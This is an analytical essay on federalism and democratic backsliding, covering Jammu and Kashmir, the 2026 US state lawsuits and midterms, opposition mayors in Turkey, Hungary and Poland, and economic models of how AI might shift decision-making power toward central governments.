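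The judges held that the government could not change Article 370 by redefining "Constituent Assembly", because that evaded the procedure for amending it. But they decided that the government had not needed to, because Article 370 was always temporary and the president had the power to end it. They reasoned that the assembly's right to make a recommendation lapsed when it dissolved in 1957, but the president's power survived. He could therefore have ended the article on his own at any time in the 62 years after that. The petitioners had argued that nobody could end it once the assembly was gone.

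The chief justice conceded that requiring the state's agreement serves no purpose if the president can agree with himself, but held that the agreement was unnecessary because applying the whole Indian constitution to the state had the same effect as ending Article 370. On the division of the state, the court ruled that Parliament can use all the powers of a state legislature during central rule, including the power to give an opinion on the state's future, and this reasoning applies to every Indian state.

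The judges did not decide whether Parliament may turn an entire state into union territories, saying they had no need to because the government's lawyer had promised that Jammu and Kashmir would regain statehood. They upheld the separation of Ladakh, ordered an election by 30 September 2024 and said that statehood should return "as soon as possible", without setting a date. In May 2024 the court refused to review the judgment.

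### The government's case and the replies

The government argues that special status encouraged separatism and held back development. Special status also meant that families who had fled to Jammu from what became Pakistan in 1947 still could not vote in state elections or hold state government jobs seventy years later. According to the home ministry, militant attacks fell from 228 in 2018 to 46 in 2023. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended the shutdown by asking how he could cut off terrorists while keeping the internet open for everyone else.

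The complaint about equal rights is strong, but Parliament or the courts could have dealt with it without abolishing the state. The fall in attacks is harder to interpret, because India and Pakistan also renewed a ceasefire in 2021. Jaishankar's argument might justify a brief cut in service during a dangerous moment, but it does not explain why schools and hospitals had to manage with 2G for a year. Critics also object that the centre changed the state's status while the state had no elected government and many of its leaders were in detention.

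### An elected government without statehood

Voters elected an assembly in September and October 2024, for the first time in ten years. The National Conference, which opposed the 2019 changes, won 42 of the 90 seats, and its leader Omar Abdullah became chief minister. His cabinet soon passed a resolution asking for statehood to be restored. India Today NE's *J&K Lt Governor approves Cabinet resolution to restore statehood* reports that the lieutenant governor, who represents the central government, approved it. The lieutenant governor still controls the police.

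In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, at Pahalgam. When petitioners asked the Supreme Court that October to enforce the promise of statehood, the government's lawyer said the attack had to be taken into account. He also said, according to Sakshi Post's *SC grants 4-weeks' time to Centre to respond to pleas*, that 99.99 percent of people there regarded the Indian government as their own. The government thus cites improved security as proof that its policy worked, but also cites poor security as a reason to delay statehood.

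In February 2026 the law minister promised a decision "very soon", according to ETV Bharat's *'You'll Get Your Right, But There's A Process To It'* (2026). Late in the year Jammu and Kashmir was still a union territory. In The Tribune's *Supreme Court verdict on Article 370 was 'completely wrong'*, Farooq Abdullah, the chief minister's father, complained that the centre had not even issued the rules dividing work between the elected government and the lieutenant governor. The chief minister wanted to add ministers to the cabinet but had to wait because the lieutenant governor was ill and away.

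## Whether federalism has slowed elected autocrats

India's federal system did not save Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy, but one case cannot show whether federations generally cope better than unitary states when an elected leader turns against democracy. Robert Kaufman, Daniel Kelemen and Burcu Kolcak compared the two groups in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* and found no reliable difference. They still think federalism helped the United States survive Donald Trump's first term and Brazil survive Jair Bolsonaro's presidency.

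### A comparison of 105 democracies

The comparison uses scores from V-Dem, a research project that asks country experts to rate political institutions. A country counted as a democracy if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for eight years in a row on an index of free and fair elections. It counted as a backslider if its score on a broader index, which also covers courts and checks on the executive, later fell well below its peak. The decline also had to appear in at least two other democracy ratings.

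| 1974–2021 | Federations | Unitary states |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 18 | 87 |
| Backsliders | 4 (22 percent) | 17 (20 percent) |
| Backsliders that became autocracies | 2 (50 percent) | 9 (53 percent) |

Backsliding was on average deeper and faster in the federations, but those differences were not statistically significant either. Kaufman and colleagues also replaced the simple split between federal and unitary states with the Regional Authority Index, and again found no relationship.

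With so few cases, one country can change the result. The two federations that became autocracies are Venezuela and India, and some specialists think India is still a democracy. If they are right, the share of federal cases that became autocracies falls from 50 percent to 25 percent.

Data on 18 federations cannot rule out that federalism halves the risk of backsliding, or that it doubles it. If federalism cut the risk from 20 percent to 10, four or more of the 18 would still backslide about one time in ten. If it raised the risk to 40 percent, four or fewer would backslide about as often. Statisticians usually reject an explanation only when such a probability is below one in twenty.

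The federations also differ too much to treat as one group, as Jenna Bednar has pointed out. For example, India's central government can take over a state, while an American president cannot dismiss a governor.

### Two conditions and four federations

Kaufman and colleagues argue that federalism restrains an aspiring autocrat only when two conditions hold. The states must control important functions such as courts, policing, elections and public services, and enough states must be run by the opposition or by ruling-party members who are independent of the leader. How many is enough depends on each country's rules for elections and lawmaking.

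| Country | Powers of the states | Who controlled the states | Result by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Ran elections and had their own courts | Republicans 22, Democrats 15, divided 13 | Remained a democracy |
| Brazil under Bolsonaro | Own taxes, health services, schools and police, but not elections | 13 of 27 governors began as his allies | Remained a democracy |
| Venezuela under Chávez | Elected governors with little money and no courts | Mostly his supporters, with two opposition governors elected in 2004 | Became an autocracy |
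| India under Modi | Limited, and the centre can suspend them | His party and its allies held 21 of 29 by 2018 | Became an autocracy, on V-Dem's scores |

In the United States, the states that Republicans fully controlled had 219 votes in the Electoral College, short of the 270 a candidate needs. Trump and his allies filed 62 lawsuits over the 2020 election and lost 61, most of them in state courts. Republican officials did not always side with Trump. Judges with Republican ties rejected his claims nearly two-thirds of the time, and Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, refused to "find" the 11,780 votes Trump needed. Raffensperger could refuse because states run elections, but he also had to be willing to.

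In Brazil, Bolsonaro's alliance with the governors soon weakened. The governors of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro broke with him, and most governors imposed pandemic restrictions that he opposed. When state police officers joined his rallies in 2021, 25 of the 27 governors promised to keep the police within the law. He lost the 2022 election by 1.8 percentage points, and most of his allies among the governors accepted the result.

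Yet a national court runs Brazil's elections, and it did the most to defend this one. Kaufman and colleagues give federalism indirect credit. They argue that strong local politicians had helped split Congress among about 30 parties, which kept Bolsonaro from assembling the disciplined majority he needed to take over the courts. This is plausible, but military leaders also refused to challenge the result, so it is hard to say how much federalism contributed.

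Venezuelans had elected their governors since 1989, but the states relied on the national government for almost all their revenue. Hugo Chávez controlled the courts and the national election council, which disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates before the local elections of 2008. Governorships gave his opponents a place to build support, and all four of his main challengers for president between 1998 and 2012 had been governors. But governors had too little power to stop him, and an oil boom paid for popular social programmes.

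India's opposition states refused to carry out a citizenship law that discriminated against Muslims, and in 2016 the Supreme Court reversed the central government's takeovers of two states. This resistance and the court's rulings slowed Narendra Modi's government but did not stop it. His party controlled only five states in 2013, and within five years the opposition had lost most of its state governments.

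These four countries are a weak test of the argument. The United States and Brazil largely met both conditions, and Venezuela and India met neither, so the comparison cannot show whether one condition would be enough. The four are also the only federal backsliders in the data, so there were no other cases to check the argument against.

### Punishment from the centre and abuse by the states

In *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?*, Gardner (2026) is more pessimistic. He accepts that subnational governments often resist an authoritarian centre, but finds that the centre tends to punish and suppress them. Whether or not the country is federal, he thinks the most likely outcome is competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the ruling party tilts them in its own favour. In an earlier chapter, *Democratic Backsliding in Federal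 States* (2025), he writes that a strong national party can spread authoritarian methods from one level of government to the other.

Gardner explained the mechanism in an essay for Eurac Research. In a democracy, a state can influence the centre through an upper house, independent courts, opposition parties and a free press. An authoritarian centre removes or controls these routes. The state can then only withhold cooperation, defy orders or try to secede, and all three become more dangerous when nothing restrains the centre from using force. Gardner compares this with ancient empires, which let conquered provinces govern themselves only in matters the rulers did not care about. The Macedonians left Athens with democratic institutions that had no real power, then abolished them after a revolt.

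Gardner's question partly differs from that of Kaufman and colleagues. Gardner asked how a democratic state would fare after the centre had become authoritarian, and he thought lasting resistance by California or New York would be virtually impossible. Kaufman and colleagues ask whether states can stop a leader before that point. Federalism could be useful before the centre becomes authoritarian but nearly useless afterwards, which would make delay dangerous.

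States can also damage democracy themselves. The political scientist Edward Gibson studied provincial strongmen in Argentina and Mexico and one-party rule in the American South. He found that such rulers stay in power by keeping their opponents' national allies out of local conflicts. Jacob Grumbach scored American states on 51 measures of electoral democracy from 2000 to 2018. Of the explanations he tested, only Republican control of a state's government clearly lowered the state's score, mainly through gerrymandering and restrictive voting rules.

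Eaton and Giraudy (2025), in *What Can Latin America Tell Us about Subnational Democratic Erosion*, argue that American institutions make democratic erosion in the states worse. No other country gives its states so much control over national elections, so a state that restricts voting can help change who governs the country. Eaton and Giraudy acknowledge that scholars dispute how much voter ID laws have reduced turnout. In Argentina and Mexico, the national government can remove an autocratic governor, which the US federal government cannot do. But a captured national government could use that power against democratic governors, so its absence in the United States also has some value.

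### Istanbul, Budapest and Warsaw

Opposition parties have often held large cities after losing the national government. Turkey, Hungary and Poland are unitary states, so their mayors have only the powers the central government delegates to them, but running a capital or a city of 16 million people still gives a politician money, staff and attention.

Ekrem İmamoğlu won Istanbul in March 2019 by about 13,000 votes. The election authority annulled the result, and he won the rerun by about 800,000. Voters re-elected him in 2024. On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University cancelled his degree, and Turkey requires presidential candidates to have one. Police arrested him the next day, shortly before his party was due to choose him as its presidential candidate. A court jailed him on corruption charges, which he denies, and the interior ministry suspended him from office. The government said the courts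 had acted independently.

Large protests followed, and police detained nearly 2,000 people. The opposition-controlled city council chose another member of İmamoğlu's party as acting mayor, so the party kept the city but lost its strongest candidate. In several mainly Kurdish cities, the ministry had replaced elected mayors with its own appointees, so the council's power to choose a successor depended on the government not doing the same here.

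In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government pressured Budapest mainly through its finances. After Gergely Karácsony was elected mayor for the opposition in 2019, the government took over local vehicle tax revenue, cut the business tax that cities could charge smaller firms, and demanded larger payments from richer municipalities. In June 2025 police banned the city's Pride march. Karácsony declared it a municipal event that needed no permission, and more than 100,000 people marched. Police did not stop the march, but they later questioned Karácsony as a suspect.

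Polish mayors controlled voter lists that the central government needed. In April 2020 the government wanted to hold a presidential election by post during the pandemic, and the post office asked local authorities for the lists. Warsaw's mayor, Rafał Trzaskowski, and many others refused because the law for the postal vote was not yet in force. The election planned for May did not take place. A split in the governing coalition mattered at least as much as the mayors' refusal, but the post office would have struggled to deliver ballots without the lists. Trzaskowski then entered the postponed election and narrowly lost. The ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in 2023.

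The mayors of these cities became national candidates, as Venezuela's governors had. That helps an opposition survive, but it also gives the ruling party a reason to attack a successful mayor before the next election.

### State lawsuits against the second Trump administration

Trump's second term is a useful test of the two conditions because Kaufman and colleagues published their argument before it began. American states still had their courts, police and control of elections. Democrats held 24 of the 50 governorships, in states with about 60 percent of the population. If the argument is right, the states should have been able to obstruct him.

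Carrier and Carothers (2025), in *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, compared Trump's first seven months back in office with backsliding in seven other countries, including Hungary, India and Turkey. They found that he moved faster than most of the leaders of those countries but had done less lasting damage to institutions.

States responded mostly by suing. California filed its hundredth case against the Trump administration in October 2026, 21 months into its term, according to *A Sobering Milestone* (2026) from the California Attorney General's Office. Trump also ordered the Postal Service to change how it handled mail ballots, which would have forced officials to redesign envelopes and enrol millions of voters in a new system. Twenty-four attorneys general together won a court order blocking the main changes, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026),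 and the Supreme Court also ruled against Trump that September.

Nevada's attorney general, Aaron Ford, put the coalition's "win rate" at about 85 percent in Boise State Public Radio's *A coalition of state attorneys general tout latest mail-in voting win* (2026). He was running for governor on his record of suing Trump, so he had a reason to count generously. A tally by the legal website Just Security covers more than 1,000 cases from all kinds of plaintiffs. Plaintiffs obtained relief in 66 percent of the cases with a ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (2026). That figure includes temporary orders, which a higher court may later overturn. The two rates cover different cases and may define success differently, so they do not show that states do better than other plaintiffs.

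A win in court also helps only if the administration obeys the ruling. Carrier and Carothers cite a July 2025 count in which plaintiffs or judges had accused the administration of flouting rulings in a third of more than 160 cases. Ford said in September 2026 that defiance was "not really happening". Both descriptions could be accurate, since Ford was speaking more than a year later and about the states' own cases.

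These lawsuits depend on federal judges, whom the states do not control. The states contribute lawyers, money, and legal standing to challenge orders that affect their own budgets and elections. They can also use them against one another. A group of 22 attorneys general led by West Virginia's persuaded a federal court to strike down a New York law that would have charged energy producers $75 billion for past emissions.

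### The National Guard and *Trump v. Illinois*

After Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles in June 2025, an appeals court let the deployment continue. He then tried to send Guard troops into Chicago and Portland, Oregon. The administration said protesters were preventing federal officers from enforcing immigration law.

Illinois sued over the Chicago deployment. The statute Trump relied on lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". His lawyers argued that "regular forces" meant civilian federal officers. In *Trump v. Illinois*, on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court decided that the phrase probably meant the regular military. On that reading, a president can use the statute only where soldiers have legal authority to enforce the law, which they usually lack. The government had not identified any such authority in Illinois, so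 the court kept the deployment on hold. Three justices dissented. A week later Trump said he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

The order was provisional, and it did not limit the president's power under the Insurrection Act to use troops against serious unrest. It also did not protect places whose governors agreed with Trump. Tennessee's governor supported a deployment in Memphis, and the governor of Texas sent about 200 of his state's Guard members to Illinois. Washington, DC, has no governor, and the president already commands its Guard. The states' power over the Guard thus restrained Trump mainly where an opponent was governor, as the second condition implies.

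### The elections of November 2026

Trump had declined to rule out sending the National Guard or federal officers to polling places, according to News From The States' *Election experts see few legal options for Trump to meddle* (2026). On election day, people voted mostly without incident. The Guard helped in at least seven states, but under the governors' command. UA.News' *National Guard to assist during midterm elections in seven US states* describes units protecting election networks from hackers and, in Washington state, unarmed members in civilian clothes watching ballot boxes.

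The administration made its most direct attempts to influence the count through the courts. It sued to stop California from counting about 20,000 ballots from people it suspected were noncitizens, but the list included many citizens. The Supreme Court refused to intervene the night before the election. An appeals court also upheld an order that the administration stop threatening state officials with prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *With US midterms underway, courts rebuff Trump's pressure on state election officials*. The administration won one ruling that night, when a judge allowed it to use law enforcement staff as poll monitors after it promised they would be unarmed.

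Alaska's Republican-run government opposed the Trump administration in a lawsuit over the state's Senate race. The Justice Department had sued to delay certification of a Democratic victory because a second candidate had the same name as the Republican senator, Dan Sullivan. The New York Times reported evidence that the campaign of the Democrat, Mary Peltola, had helped recruit the second candidate, which she denied. Lawyers for the state called the administration's case "meritless", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration moves to drop challenge to Alaska’s U.S. Senate race* (2026), and a lower court dismissed it.

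Peltola won by about 12,000 votes, more than two and a half times the total for the other Sullivan. The department then moved to drop its appeal. The Republican governor still said he was unsure whether she would be seated, but the lieutenant governor, also a Republican, oversees Alaska's elections. The state certified the result on 23 November, as KYUK's *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts* (2026) reports. Like Raffensperger in 2020, state officials had the power to refuse a president of their own party and were willing to use it. But Peltola's large margin made their position much easier than it would have been in a race decided by a few hundred votes.

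Democrats finished with 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The day after most races were called, *Map shows Democratic governors' dramatic surge amid GOP wipeout* (Gooding, 2026) estimated that about 75 percent of Americans would live under Democratic governors, and about 53 percent in states where Democrats also controlled the legislature.

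This strengthens the opposition's hold on the states before the 2028 presidential election, which many of the new governors will help to run. Trump was unpopular and voters turned against his party almost everywhere, so federalism did not produce the result. But the states kept the election in the hands of officials he could not dismiss. Democrats also won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January 2027 Congress will be able to check Trump too, which will make it harder to tell how much any further restraint is due to the states.

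## Local knowledge as a reason for decentralized government, and what AI does to it

American states ran the November 2026 elections because the law gives them that job. Economists have a different argument for leaving work to lower governments, which is that local people know things the centre cannot easily find out. This knowledge also gives local people power, because a centre that needs it has to keep them cooperative and so has a selfish reason to tolerate some independence. AI may make the knowledge easier to collect from a distance.

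### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against economists who thought that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently, saying that nobody could ever give the board that information. A panel of experts might well gather the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Later economists call much of this tacit knowledge, know-how that its holder cannot easily write down or pass on.

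Hayek thought this knowledge was hard to send to the capital because conditions change daily and a report is soon out of date. A central board also has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The board would therefore have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

Hayek was defending markets, though, not provincial governments. The man on the spot also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and in a market he can learn enough from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without knowing why. A town council choosing between a bridge repair and a new nurse has no such price to go by. Hayek's essay explains why a ministry may not know which bridge is failing, but it gives the council little help in deciding what the repair is worth to anyone outside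 the town.

### Oates's theorem

In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates made the case for local government more exact. His decentralization theorem compares towns that each choose their own level of a public service with a central government that provides the same level everywhere. If the service costs the same either way and affects only the town that provides it, local choice is at least as good and usually better. According to *Optimal fiscal federalism*, Oates saw federal structures as a balance between the inefficiency of overly uniform central services and the inefficiency of towns ignoring benefits that spill over to their neighbours.

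Suppose one town wants two buses an hour and another wants six. Each town loses $1,000 times the square of the gap between the number of buses it gets and the number it wants. If the central government provides four buses an hour everywhere, each town is two buses off and loses $4,000, for a total loss of $8,000. If the towns decide for themselves, neither loses anything.

Now suppose that people also ride the other town's buses, so the best number of buses in each town, counting the benefit to both, is one more than the town would choose alone. Local choice then costs $2,000 in all, still less than a uniform service. But if the spillover raises the best number in each town by three, local choice costs $18,000, while a uniform service of seven buses still costs $8,000.

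*Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a model by Besley and Coate with the same pattern, in which local provision is better unless spillovers are strong. The central government can also leave the choice to the towns and pay part of the cost of services that help their neighbours.

The theorem assumes that the centre treats every town alike. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gave two reasons why it would. A central agency finds it hard to learn what people want in each place, and even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to give one area more than another. AI might help the agency learn what people want, but it would not remove the political pressure.

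### Knowledge, preferences and accountability

Advocates of local government often don't distinguish between the claims that local people know more, that they want different things, and that they can hold local officials to account. Better information at the centre would affect each claim differently.

| Claim | Example | What better information at the centre would change |
|---|---|---|
| Local people know more | A road crew knows which drain floods | The centre could learn this too |
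| Local people want different things | One town prefers more buses, another lower taxes | The centre could learn of the difference but might still impose one policy |
| Local voters can hold officials to account | Voters remove a mayor who neglects the drains | The centre could catch the mayor too, but would judge him by its own aims |

It is unclear how much preferences differ between places. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Rhode and Strumpf that found communities growing more similar in their taxes, spending and population, although they should grow less alike if people move to towns whose services suit them. Another study found some sorting, since incomes within school districts varied less in metropolitan areas with more districts. The gain from letting places differ may therefore be shrinking in some countries, regardless of AI.

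### A model of headquarters and two managers

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) apply Hayek's argument to firms and ask what would change if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. They conclude that control would move towards headquarters. Their model assumes that such AI exists and does not predict when it will arrive.

A headquarters and two local managers produce something together. In a café chain, for example, either the local manager or headquarters could own each café. The model has three stages:

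1. The parties agree on who will own the cafés.
2. Each party makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.
3. They produce, and then divide the proceeds.

Headquarters and the two managers divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. In a third of the possible orders, a given manager joins last, after headquarters and the other manager. In a sixth, he joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining half, he joins before headquarters and adds only what he could produce alone, because the two managers cannot work together without headquarters.

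Ownership changes these amounts, and so changes how much effort each party makes. The comparison depends on two numbers:

- λ (lambda), the coordination multiplier, is how many times more an extra hour of effort yields when a group has both cafés to work with instead of one. It is at least 1.
- α (alpha), local autonomy, is what an extra hour yields when a manager runs his café alone, as a share of what it yields when he runs it with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

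Suppose an extra hour yields $60 when a manager works with headquarters and only his own café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the yield in that pairing is 60λ, and the manager receives a sixth of it, or 10λ. If he owns his café, he receives a sixth of $60 plus half of what he could produce alone, or 10 + 30α. (His share from the complete group is the same either way.) Central ownership therefore gives him more reason to work if 10λ > 10 + 30α, which simplifies to

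λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. With α at 0.2, the condition is met when λ exceeds 1.6. If a manager can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership can also be better when λ is below the threshold, if headquarters' investment matters much more than what the managers do.

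So far the model leaves out Hayek's point. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add it by assuming that a café is useless without its manager's knowledge, which he cannot hand over. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it works with only one manager, the other café adds nothing without the manager who understands it, so the multiplier drops out of the calculation. With α at 0.2, the manager receives $10 for his extra hour under central ownership and $16 if he owns the café. Headquarters has the same incentives in both cases, so local ownership is better however large the gains from coordination might have been.

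If AI can turn the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the original condition applies again. Some firms partly did this long before capable AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to set when each shop mixed dough, which varieties it promoted and when it handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

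Hayek also doubted that any one mind could handle all the information even if it arrived. In a larger version of the model, there are N similar managers and headquarters can process only K of their branches. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)).

With 50 branches and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can process ten of them needs λ above about 6. If AI lets it process all 50, λ needs to be above only about 1.2.

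Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may do badly on rare cases with little data, and that local managers may react better in turbulent times. They also note that the law can require local or human decisions even when central ones would be cheaper.

### Goldfarb's reply

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. His example is a franchise, where headquarters knows about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a written manual. AI could give local owners the knowledge headquarters has, so that a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without a franchiser. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge.

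In the model, this could raise α. If a manager could achieve alone 60 percent of what he achieves with headquarters, instead of 20 percent, the threshold for λ would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can flow outward, but they expect centralization to win where branches depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is about whether AI will do more for coordination or for independence. None of these papers measures α or λ for a real organization.

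Goldfarb's argument also depends on many people having access to capable models. He expects this because personal computers, the internet and mobile phones all spread quickly. By the same reasoning, a small city with a good model could check a ministry's traffic forecast or draft its own building code. It would gain less independence if the ministry had a much better model or could cut off the city's access.

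### Why a province is not a café

Goldfarb has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from this model, and several of the model's premises fail for governments. In the model, the parties agree on who owns what and choose the arrangement that produces the most in total. A manager who gives up his café can ask for something in return, but Russian voters took part in no negotiation when they lost the right to elect governors in 2004.

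A firm can also add up its profits, but a country whose towns disagree about whether to build a road or keep a forest has no agreed total to maximize. The model therefore leaves out the different preferences in Oates's theorem. And most provinces, unlike a manager who owns his café, cannot leave with their assets.

The model also rules out cooperation between managers. This simplifies the mathematics but removes the provinces' main defence. China's governors resisted Li Peng together after 1989, and 24 American attorneys general together won the order against Trump's changes to mail voting. A model in which managers can deal only with the centre cannot explain why they succeeded.

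Finally, the model assigns no value to dividing power as a protection against abuse. A chain that mistreats its managers may lose them and its customers to a rival, but a party that has captured the central government has usually already suppressed its rivals.

One premise that transfers fairly well is that people at the top would make more decisions themselves if they could find out what those below them know. Two studies of China are relevant, although neither involves capable AI.

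### Village elections in China

In the 1980s, about 700,000 village governments ran the daily affairs of nearly a billion people in rural China, and the country's leadership could not tell which village officials were idle or corrupt. Peng Zhen, a senior legislator, said in 1987 that the leadership could not supervise them even with 48 hours in a day. Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China*, argue that this is why the government let villagers elect their chairmen, whom the Communist Party had previously appointed. Villagers could see what a chairman was doing, and their supervision cost the state very little. But an elected chairman had little reason to enforce the government's unpopular orders.

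The study uses records from 217 villages for 1986 to 2005. Villages began holding elections in different years, and the timing seems to have been unrelated to their characteristics, so the researchers could compare villages that already had elections with those that did not. Elected chairmen spent more on public works and leased less village land to businesses, a common source of corruption. They also granted more exemptions from the one-child policy, about one extra a year for every ten villages, compared with an average of five. *Why Did China Experiment with and then Abandon Village Elections?*, a summary of the study by the research centre Stanford SCCEI, reports that chairmen could also sign more decisions alone, an increase equal to 22 percent of the average.

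Village elections still take place, but chairmen have lost much of their authority since the early 2000s. A national reform in 2003 stopped villages from charging fees for public works. County governments, which supervise the villages, then began to control village accounts and station officials there for a day or two each week.

Martinez-Bravo and colleagues found that between 2002 and 2017, counties with more money cut village autonomy more, and that counties cut it less in villages that were hard to reach. This is what we would expect if counties had tolerated autonomy because supervision was expensive. The study measured a county's capacity by its revenue as a share of the local economy. When that share rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), the number of decisions a chairman could sign alone fell by 0.42 standard deviations. The fall was about a third smaller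 in a village one standard deviation farther from the county seat.

These estimates come from the study's 2021 version and cover only 101 of the villages, and revenue is an indirect measure of the ability to supervise. Counties that grew richer may also have changed in other ways, although the pattern held when the researchers controlled for economic growth, urbanization and the career prospects of county party leaders. The researchers say that capacity made recentralization possible, and that changes in national priorities may have affected when it happened.

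Similarly, when oil revenue rose in Indonesia in the late 1970s, Suharto's government kept village elections but took away much of the elected leaders' power. In both countries the villages had only delegated autonomy, so a province with constitutional protection might have kept more of its power.

### Automatic pollution monitors

China's air pollution data offer a more direct test of what technology can do, because automatic monitors replaced readings that local officials could influence. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020; journal version 2022) studied the change in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* Cities automated their monitoring on different days, which allowed 654 separate comparisons of readings just before and just after a switch, a method called regression discontinuity. Real pollution should not jump on the day the equipment changes, so a jump in the readings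 suggests that the earlier ones were wrong.

Reported PM10, the concentration of small particles in the air, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were accurate, the old ones had understated pollution by about a quarter. The understatement was larger in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air.

Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held up with different weather data and statistical choices. They also checked satellite measurements of haze, which local officials cannot alter. These did not jump in the full sample when monitoring changed, and the jump in one smaller sample was too small to matter, so the air probably did not happen to get worse just as the new monitors came on.

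Online searches for face masks tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 28 percent. Residents had evidently not known how bad their air was. Local officials had used their control of information against residents as well as against the centre, so in this case residents benefited somewhat when local government lost that advantage.

The study is better evidence about sensors than about AI. A particle count fits easily into statistics, so it is not the kind of knowledge Hayek meant. A monitor can replace an official who reports a number, but not one who knows which factory owner will keep a promise to install a filter. AI that reads inspection notes, complaints and recorded calls might capture some of that knowledge, but this is an inference. Officials could respond by writing less down.

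### If the centre no longer needs to ask

Even if AI let the centre learn everything local officials know, towns would still want different things. A centre under pressure to treat everyone equally would still give many of them a service that suited somewhere else. A captured centre might be more willing to treat places differently, but for its own purposes. With detailed information about each town, a ruling party could more precisely reward its supporters and punish its opponents, a method Weingast and his co-authors call "tragic brilliance".

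The division of power would also remain a good reason for autonomy. A state can check the centre, as Madison wanted, even if the centre knows more about local roads and has better data on every resident. It can still serve its residents by suing, running its own elections or refusing to hand over records.

But these are reasons for residents to want autonomy. The centre may not share them, and AI could weaken its own reasons for allowing autonomy. Suppose the centre gains 10 a year from local officials' knowledge and loses 6 to their disobedience, so autonomy is worth 4 to it. Direct control would end the disobedience, but without the officials' help the centre would gain only 5 from local knowledge, and it would spend 3 on supervision. Direct control is therefore worth only 2, and the centre leaves the officials alone. If AI raises the gain from 5 to 8 and cuts the cost of supervision to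 2, direct control is worth 6, and the centre has a reason to take over even though the officials are no more disobedient than before.

Goldfarb's argument could also lead to the opposite conclusion. If AI made local governments much better at things the centre wants done, such as building roads or teaching children, autonomy might be worth 7 instead of 4. A centre that cared mainly about results would then keep it, but one that feared losing power might not, because more capable local governments would also be better able to oppose it.

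Constitutional autonomy gives a province some protection from this calculation. A city or village with delegated autonomy has much less. It may keep its elections but lose control of its budget, as Chinese villages did.

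## Tax autonomy when AI concentrates taxable value

Mexico held local elections throughout the rule of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), but in the 1980s the average local government got more than 80 percent of its revenue from higher levels of government. The party could therefore punish a town for voting for the opposition.

### How transfers can punish voters

*Tragic Brilliance* (Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast, 2008) models this method of control. The title refers to the tragedy of voters helping to keep in power a party they want gone, and the brilliance of getting them to do so through elections that look like a free choice.

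Suppose a town spends $1,000 a year on each resident, and $800 of that comes from the centre. If the town elects the opposition and the centre withholds $500, residents lose half their services. If every town voted for the opposition, the ruling party would lose national power and could not punish anyone, but no town can count on the others to do so. A town that raised $800 itself could lose at most $200, so its residents could vote as they liked with much less risk.

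Weingast reports that when Ciudad Juárez and Chihuahua became the first two cities to vote in the opposition, in 1983, they lost roughly half their budgets. He also cites a later study of 1,800 municipalities, which found that those supporting the opposition received a quarter less revenue on average. Opposition towns tended to be richer and more urban, so grants meant for poor places may explain part of that gap. Even with this punishment, the PRI eventually lost the presidency in 2000.

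The PRI used land in a similar way. It gave farms to communities of peasants, who could not sell or lease the land or borrow against it. Many farms were too poor to survive without subsidized water, seed and fertilizer, so the farmers had to keep voting for the party that supplied these.

### Limits on conditional grants in the United States

Federal grants supply about a third of American states' revenue. Most of the money is for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Congress distributes much of the grant money by formula, which makes it harder to cut off one state for its politics. But Congress can attach conditions to the grants, within some limits set by the Supreme Court.

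In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. It held that federal spending must serve the general welfare, and that Congress's conditions must be clearly stated, relate to the purpose of the grant, and not require a state to violate the Constitution. The court warned that pressure could at some point become compulsion, but South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

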